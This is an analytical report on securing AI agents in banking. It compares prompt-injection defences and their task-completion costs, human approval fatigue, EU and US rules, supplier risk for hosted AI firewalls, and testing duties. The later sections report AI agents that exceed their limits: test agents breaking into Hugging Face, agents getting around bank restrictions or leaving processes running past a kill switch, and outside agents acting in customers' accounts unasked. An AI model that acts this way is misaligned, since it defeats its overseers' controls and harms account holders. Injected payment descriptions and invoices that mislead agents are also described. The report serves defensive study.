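Strict controls also stop agents from doing useful work. In the table, the second row's baseline is CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. A dash means the test did not cover that design.

| Test | Baseline | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo under attack, as reported by CaMeL's designers | 84% | – | 77% |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2, no attack (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | – | 37.5% |
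| Three AgentDojo groups under attack, Qwen2.5-7B (Narisetty and colleagues) | 45.2% | 27.1% | – |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o, no attack | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |

The last two rows come from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which includes 60 tasks that force an agent to change its plan as it learns more. For example, a shop's checkout page might require the agent to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks because it fixes its program in advance. *DRIFT* (2025) reports the same result for six open-ended tasks in AgentDojo, two of them in banking. Progent can adapt, but its LLM had difficulty assigning permissions among dozens of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything useful.

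Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. A bank would probably allow such questions, which might let the agents complete more of the tasks. CaMeL's 37.5% completion rate is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, because it comes from only 16 tasks run three times each. Randori completed 75% of the same tasks with its checks on, so strict tracking doesn't have to leave this many tasks unfinished.

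An invoice agent suits these designs better than a general assistant does. Its steps are nearly the same every time, so the bank can write the plan and permissions in advance. Narisetty and colleagues found that adding Progent did not reduce the number of banking tasks completed under the fixed attack, although the small model completed only 31.9% of them either way. Progent also needed about 15 times as many LLM calls per task, which would noticeably raise a bank's computing costs, especially for simple, frequent payments.

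### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a bank can apply before writing any code. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

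The invoice agent has all three properties. The bank could remove the untrustworthy input by accepting invoices only through a portal where verified suppliers fill in fixed fields, although someone who stole a supplier's account could still submit a false invoice. It could remove the access to sensitive systems by having the agent only extract data from invoices, on a machine with no connection to supplier records or payments. Or it could keep both and require a person to release the payments the agent prepares.

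An agent may also switch between permitted combinations during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets that access. Text it read earlier can still mislead it, but it cannot send internal data out.

Meta says the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", which is true only if ordinary software blocks the missing property. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no attack success rates or counts of completed tasks. Depending on the bank's choice, the rule removes functions or takes up employees' time.

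### SecureBank: possible loss as part of the access decision

A fixed limit of €5,000 treats a payment of €4,900 to a new supplier like one to a supplier the bank has paid for ten years. Biao (2025), in *SecureBank*, proposes that a zero-trust system should consider the possible financial loss each time it decides on a request. The policy decision point would calculate a score:

Θ = wᵢI + w_dD + w_cC − wᵣR

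I stands for trust in the requester's identity, D for the state of the device, C for how well the request fits its context, and R for financial risk. Each bank chooses the weights w. R can reflect the amount, the importance of the service and a fraud prediction. The system allows low-risk requests, requires another proof of identity for medium-risk ones, and blocks the highest-risk ones or passes them to an analyst.

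This would be sensible to add to an agent's policy check. When an injection misleads a genuine agent, financial risk may be the only term in the score that changes. Asking the agent to prove its identity again would be useless, so the extra check should go to the employee who selected the invoice.

Biao tested only the fraud prediction, using a public dataset of 284,807 European card transactions made over two days, 492 of them fraudulent. A simple statistical model learned from 60% of the transactions. Biao used another 20% to choose the threshold for flagging transactions, weighting each missed fraud 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. On the final 20%, the model flagged 107 transactions, 76 of them fraudulent, and missed 23 frauds.

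These results show that a bank can set a fraud threshold by cost. They don't measure protection against prompt injection, because the dataset contains no language models, agents or invoices. The test also assigned the same cost to every missed fraud, whatever the amount, so it did not really test weighing financial loss. Biao describes the rest of the architecture as a design that still needs evaluation.

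### Harm from an assistant that can only talk

A customer assistant that only reads transactions and answers questions can satisfy the Rule of Two, because it cannot change anything or contact outsiders. The Bunq test showed that such an assistant can still mislead a customer. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome that the rule does not cover. Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text, and CaMeL explicitly excludes them, so neither system would solve the Bunq problem.

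Meta's post contains one useful measure, which is that its example travel assistant may open only web addresses supplied by a trusted source, never ones the model composed. A bank can apply the same rule to links in answers. The model chooses from a list of the bank's own pages and the app inserts the address, so a false message could no longer lead to a counterfeit log-in page.

The app can also show important facts, such as balances and payee names, in a separate panel taken directly from core banking, where a misled model cannot change them. Customers would still need to know that the panel is more reliable than the conversation. Neither measure would stop an assistant from telling a customer to phone a fraudster, so the app would need to check phone numbers as well. False advice in plain words has no fixed format to check, so the bank has to rely on filters or keep strangers' text out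 of the assistant's context.

### People who approve by habit

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person. In tests of Progent, a human reviewer reduced the attack success rate to 0%. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never give an agent unrestricted use of a payment tool. A tired employee with a long queue may be less careful. Meta says its rule can fail when users end up "blindly confirming" a warning, and Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can target the reviewer directly.

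Shi and colleagues simulated a careless reviewer by automatically approving every expansion of the rules. Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from that simulation, so its other rules still stopped most fixed attacks. The rate rose only slightly when the researchers added three attacks designed to obtain such approvals. These results show that Progent doesn't depend entirely on its reviewer, but they don't measure how often real people approve harmful requests. Narisetty and colleagues don't measure that either, although their protocol would count how often a system asks for approval.

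The best way to keep people from approving requests out of habit is to ask them less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. Suppose an invoice team's agent prepares 500 payments a day. If an employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take over four hours, and nearly all the payments are harmless. If the rules send only 5% of them for review, the employee can spend five minutes on each of the 25 and finish in about two hours.

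If the model writes the explanation on the reviewer's approval screen, an injection can make a fraudulent payment sound routine. Ordinary code should instead fill in the screen with the payee's registered name, the amount, and any difference from the purchase order or the supplier's earlier payments. A bank can also apply the distinction Darapaneni and colleagues make between recommending, deciding and executing. The agent recommends a payment, the employee decides, and a separate payment system executes exactly what the employee saw. If anything changes after approval, the payment has to be reviewed again.

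A bank can also measure the problem in its own offices. It could occasionally queue a test payment that has an obvious error and cannot move any money, then count how many employees approve it.

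## What do supervisors expect, and what are banks doing?

Financial supervisors usually tell banks to limit access, test their systems and manage their suppliers, but let them choose the technology. The binding rules below, from the EU and New York, set general duties. An AI firewall is one possible way to meet some of them.

### The EU's law on digital resilience

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025. Its rules on security, testing and suppliers cover a bank's computer systems in general, so they also cover AI services. They don't mention zero trust, prompt injection or the filtering of a model's text.

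Some of the rules still push a bank towards a zero-trust design. DORA requires a bank to limit access to "what is required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only", which is the principle of least privilege. The bank must also use strong authentication, protect its cryptographic keys, and be able to cut or segment its network connections instantly so that a problem in one system doesn't spread to others. For a customer assistant, that could mean disconnecting the application from its tools and from core banking while the ordinary app keeps working.

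A bank must also keep an inventory of its systems and the links between them, and assess the risks whenever it makes a major change to its network or procedures. Giving a payment tool to an assistant that could previously only read data would probably count as a major change. DORA requires detection systems to have several layers of control and defined alert thresholds. An AI firewall could be one of those layers, but so could software that detects unusual tool calls.

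The law allows smaller and simpler institutions to do less. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is also binding, adds technical standards on the tools, methods and policies for managing these risks.

### New York's regulation and its letters

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises state-chartered banks, licensed branches of foreign banks, insurers and other financial companies. These institutions must follow its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500. DFS also publishes letters on how to apply the regulation to new risks.

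The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) imposed no new rules in its October 2024 letter on AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024). DFS described two risks from attackers who use AI and two from a company's own use of it: exposure of the large amounts of private data that AI tools collect, and dependence on suppliers. It advised companies to give users access only to the sensitive data their jobs require, and to monitor their AI applications for unusual activity.

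DFS issued two more letters on 21 May 2026. In one, it warned security chiefs about advanced models that help attackers find and exploit software flaws faster. In the other, it listed measures for periods of heightened threat, such as segmenting networks, reviewing privileged accounts and fixing known flaws quickly. DWT's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), another law firm's summary, stresses that these letters create no new legal requirements either.

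The 2026 letters are mainly about criminals who use AI to attack a bank's software. A payment description that misleads the bank's own assistant is a different problem, although segmentation limits the damage from both. Neither law firm's summary mentions zero trust, prompt injection or filtering a model's text.

Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore the letters. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* notes that DFS has cited earlier letters in consent orders, which settle enforcement cases. DWT expects examiners to ask whether a bank has segmented its network and whether its logs and alerts are good enough for fast, AI-assisted attacks. A bank that decides against a recommended measure should therefore write down why.

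Like DFS, two security agencies have published advisories about AI-assisted attacks, according to DWT: Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate. Security agencies have addressed prompt injection more directly than bank supervisors have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned about it at length, and the six agencies' guidance on AI agents recommends injection filters.

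### The US Treasury and NIST frameworks

In February 2026 the US Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to the financial industry (Watson, 2026, *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*). The framework is voluntary and came out of a partnership between the Treasury and private companies. It has 230 control objectives, according to *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) by KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells related services. The sample objectives described in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Braswell, 2026) include monitoring the risks of AI from outside suppliers.

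The Treasury's companion AI Lexicon, a shared vocabulary for the industry, does include prompt injection and guardrails. The law firm ZwillGen says the lexicon is optional, doesn't represent official Treasury views, and doesn't determine what a private contract means. A bank and its filter supplier could still agree to use its definitions. But a supplier's promise to block prompt injection would mean little unless they also agreed on what counts as a successful attack, because the tests in earlier sections counted success in several different ways.

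NIST also began work in April on a version of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. Until 6 October, it took comments on a draft framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. That framework could eventually give banks a common way to test detectors.

The clearest reference to AI firewalls comes from an industry framework by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. The framework lists prompt injection as a risk and "User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering" as a countermeasure. It also includes isolating agents from one another and protecting their credentials. Banks can choose to adopt the framework, but no supervisor enforces it.

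| Text | Legal force | Zero trust, prompt injection or filtering of a model's text |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU law | None of them in its rules on security, testing and suppliers |
| New York's Part 500 and DFS letters | The regulation is binding; the letters are guidance | None of them in the two law firms' summaries of the letters |
| US Treasury framework and lexicon | Voluntary | The lexicon includes prompt injection and guardrails |
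| NIST's infrastructure profile and testing framework | Voluntary and still in development | No final text yet |
| Six agencies' guidance on agents | Advice | All three |
| FINOS framework | Voluntary industry framework | Prompt injection and filtering |

### When the filter belongs to a supplier

Many AI firewalls are hosted services, so a bank that buys one also takes on a supplier that handles sensitive data and can interrupt a service. The supplier has to read a prompt to score it, so it receives whatever a customer types to the bank. If the filter checks the whole context, the supplier also receives the customer's transactions. If the bank has set the filter to fail closed, the assistant stops working whenever the filter does.

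Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties even when a supplier does the work. Before signing a contract, it must investigate the supplier, assess the risks and look for conflicts of interest. It must enter the contract in a register, which supervisors can ask to see. It must also be able to end the contract if the supplier seriously breaches its terms or turns out to have weak security.

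The heaviest duties apply when the service supports a critical or important function, which is broadly one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances or the continuity of its services. A chatbot that only gives opening hours is unlikely to qualify. An assistant that a bank relies on as heavily as Bunq does on its own probably would, as would a filter that every automated payment has to pass through.

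For these functions, DORA requires the bank to consider concentration risk, the danger of depending too much on one supplier. The bank must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already has other important contracts with the same company or a closely connected one. The second question applies to Cloudflare's AI filter because it is part of Cloudflare's WAF. A bank that uses both could lose both in an outage like the one in December 2025. A bank that rents a Google model and checks its prompts with Google's Model Armor would depend on one company for the model and the filter.

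Using a second company for the filter reduces that dependence, but it means one more company reads the prompts. DORA requires the bank to weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives but doesn't prescribe one. It also requires the bank to consider the supplier's subcontractors, especially those outside the EU. A bank should therefore ask whether a filter company scores prompts on its own computers or sends them to another company's model.

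The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. Replacing a detector is hard because two detectors can give the same text very different scores, and even retraining a single detector can change its best threshold. A bank that had to switch in a hurry would either guess the new threshold or run without a filter while it worked one out. It can prepare by keeping a collection of harmless and hostile text from its own services, and by running a second detector that logs its results without blocking anything.

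Supplier updates cause a similar problem. DORA requires a bank to record, test and approve changes to its systems, but the supplier of a hosted filter may retrain its detector at any time. The bank should ask for a contract that gives it advance notice of such changes or lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

DFS gave similar advice in New York in May 2026, recommending that companies identify their critical suppliers and tell them specifically what they must do about security and software flaws. Part 500 doesn't apply to these suppliers directly, but DWT notes that their contracts may pass on some of the regulation's obligations.

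A bank can avoid sending prompts to a filter company by running an open detector on its own servers, but it then has to update the detector itself. The open detectors in the earlier tests also either missed many attacks or blocked a lot of harmless text. For an assistant with little access, a hosted filter may not be worth adding a new supplier. A payment agent probably needs the filter's protection, but the bank should keep the agent's permissions narrow enough to limit the damage if the supplier fails.

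### What testing rules ask for

DORA requires banks to run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent but can be the bank's own employees, and the bank must deal with every weakness they find. The law's examples include vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

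None of these examples mentions prompts. A bank could scan its assistant's servers every year without learning how the model responds to a malicious payment description. A supervisor could object that the scan was not an appropriate test of an AI service, but under the law, that is a matter of judgement.

Supervisors select larger or riskier institutions that must also carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers use intelligence about real attackers and work on live systems. The bank then gives its supervisor a summary of the findings and its plan for fixing them. This testing comes closest to the adaptive tests in which researchers defeated most filters, and it could easily include a transfer like the one in the Bunq case.

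Suppliers may have to take part in these tests. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, DORA allows several banks to run one pooled test of the supplier, led by one of them. Pooled testing would suit a hosted AI filter, because an attack that gets past the filter at one bank may well get past it at others.

Banks that the EU classes as significant may use only external testers. Other banks may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must bring in external testers for every third test, or once every nine years at the normal interval.

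Chen and colleagues found that attackers' techniques change from one quarter to the next, so a bank that tested its filter only as part of the three-yearly exercise would have little idea how well it worked in between. DORA requires regular tests of a bank's detection mechanisms, which should include an AI firewall if the bank counts it as one. The bank would do well to repeat the tests after every change to the model, the detector or the agent's tools.

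The law also requires banks to test their continuity and recovery plans every year, including scenarios of cyber-attacks and a switch to backup systems. A bank could add the failure of an AI filter to these scenarios to check whether the assistant then handles only general questions, as its designers intended.

### How banks responded to the agent swarms

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No bank was involved, but banks also run agents, and by September the industry was discussing what it called agent swarms.

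On 14 September, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, and PNC's president, Mark Wiedman, acknowledged public alarm about AI and said their banks were working to control the risks (Place, 2026, *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears*). In *11 ways banks can counter the threat of AI agent swarms*, published the same day, Crosman (2026) warned bankers about agents that launch attacks without being told to.

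That threat differs from prompt injection because when an agent misbehaves on its own, there is no hostile text for a filter to find. Limits on what the agent can access work in either case, since they apply regardless of why it made the request.

The reported changes at banks are mostly of this second kind. In November, Reuters described them on the basis of unnamed sources, and The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) relayed its report. Several large and mid-sized US banks had set up teams to study how the models got around their restrictions and whether the same could happen in their own systems. Banks had then tightened the controls on their own agents in several ways:

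- They separated agents more firmly from critical systems and from other technology.
- They brought agents into the systems that manage employees' identities and access, and restricted the agents' credentials.
- They limited how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do.
- They kept passwords, activity records and security controls out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did.
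- They isolated test environments from the systems they use for daily business.

Some of these controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them. They were also studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials. An agent that finds a password in a file could get around every limit placed on its own account.

Banks were also reviewing kill switches, which disconnect an agent from other systems. A good kill switch has to find any processes the agent has started, which could keep running without it. Shutting down an agent can stop the work it was doing, so banks were testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

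The report doesn't name any of these banks, so outsiders can't check how widely or how well they have introduced the controls. Another survey, covered in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, suggests that many banks still lack basic controls. That is bad news for supervisors, though a small bank that uses AI only to summarise documents needs a kill switch less than one with payment agents. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told the publication that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". Chabria wants banks to decide in advance who may use the switch, what should trigger it, what replaces the agent, and who tells the regulator and the customers.

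*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European bank regulators were scrutinising AI agents, the safeguards around them and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

AI firewalls don't appear in these accounts, and neither does a model gateway at a named bank. Banks may well use both without disclosing it, since they have good reasons to keep attackers from learning which filters they bought. The measures they have discussed concern identity, separation and recovery, where their security teams have decades of experience.

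Nikhil Goel, an engineer at the security company Theom.ai, told Watson that an agent in a staff tool shouldn't get a blanket copy of an employee's permissions. Goel recommends that each request carry the employee's identity, so that the access decision and the log can both be traced to a responsible person. Theom.ai sells controls of this kind, but the advice matches what Chandramouli and Butcher recommend for services in general.

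### Outside agents in customers' accounts

In October 2026, US banks also acted against outside AI agents that log in as a customer, using the user name and password she gave them. The bank's own model may not be involved.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks had detected such agents in customers' accounts. Some agents had tried to do things the customers apparently hadn't asked for, and some had contacted call centres. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so the agents break the banks' rules even when the customer has agreed to their use. One executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell whether an agent was acting for the customer or had got into the account without permission.

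| Company | Reported position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms; says it has seen no rogue ones |
| JPMorgan Chase | Restricts outside agents and is developing tools to manage the risk |
| Bank of America and Citi | Restrict outside agents |
| Charles Schwab (a brokerage) | Blocks unauthorised agents |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of the agents the company has blocked, which he described as "not many".

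The size of the problem is therefore unclear. Unnamed executives told Mills that the situation was horrifying, while the two companies that commented on their own experience said they had seen few such agents or no rogue ones. Both accounts could be true if many agents go undetected and so are missing from companies' counts.

Responsibility for losses is also uncertain. According to Dunya News, a person in the industry told Reuters that a bank cannot treat a transaction as unauthorised if the customer shared her log-in details. On that view, a customer who gave her details to an AI agent might have trouble getting her money back if the agent paid the wrong person.

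An AI firewall in front of the bank's assistant does very little here unless the outside agent starts chatting with that assistant. The agent runs on another company's servers, so the bank cannot read its context or filter what goes into it. The bank receives only a log-in and a series of requests that look much like a customer's. It can check for signs of automation, change its terms of service and block what it recognises.

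Most banks are moving towards giving customers' agents read-only access, which they already give to budgeting apps such as Quicken. This limits the damage an agent can do, as least privilege does for a bank's own agent. But the customer's agent would still read the payment descriptions in the account. A stranger's text there could mislead it, as the tester's text misled Bunq's assistant, and the agent might then leak the customer's data or misuse an account she holds elsewhere. A bank could reduce this risk by leaving the descriptions out of the data it shares, but this would make budgeting apps less useful.

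Banks can't keep these agents out forever, and several executives told Mills that customers will want to use them. Six banks have published voluntary principles for purchases through agents, which Watson says focus on trust, security and accountability. Some banks are also planning what they would do after a serious incident, so that they can quickly secure customers' accounts or restore access to them.

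### Low-risk tasks and how many banks use agents

The six cyber-security agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* similarly predicts that banks will have to stick to limited, low-risk tasks until they have better ways to manage the risks of agents.

The big US banks all already use AI agents in areas that include wealth management, payments and transactions, according to The News International. PYMNTS, citing a Reuters report from July, also lists client vetting, treasury and trading. Almost all of this work involves sensitive data, and some of it is plainly high-risk.

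The conflict may be smaller in practice, because an agent in wealth management might only draft a report that an adviser then checks. But banks want agents to do more than draft. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, JPMorgan's data chief, Teresa Heitsenrether, described models that can reason about a problem, use tools and work within applications to complete a task.

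Surveys give a rough idea of how common AI agents are. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites an American Banker survey in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents and 33% said it was running pilots. SoundHound AI, which sells conversational agents, commissioned the survey. The company has more to gain from the finding that 70% of the leaders expected agents to have a significant or game-changing impact on banking than from the 18% figure, so the 18% is easier to believe.

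EMARKETER also says that banks are concentrating on internal uses, and that compliance, costs and inertia are holding them back. Agents that don't deal with customers can still be risky, because they may read text from outside the bank, such as complaint letters and supplier invoices.
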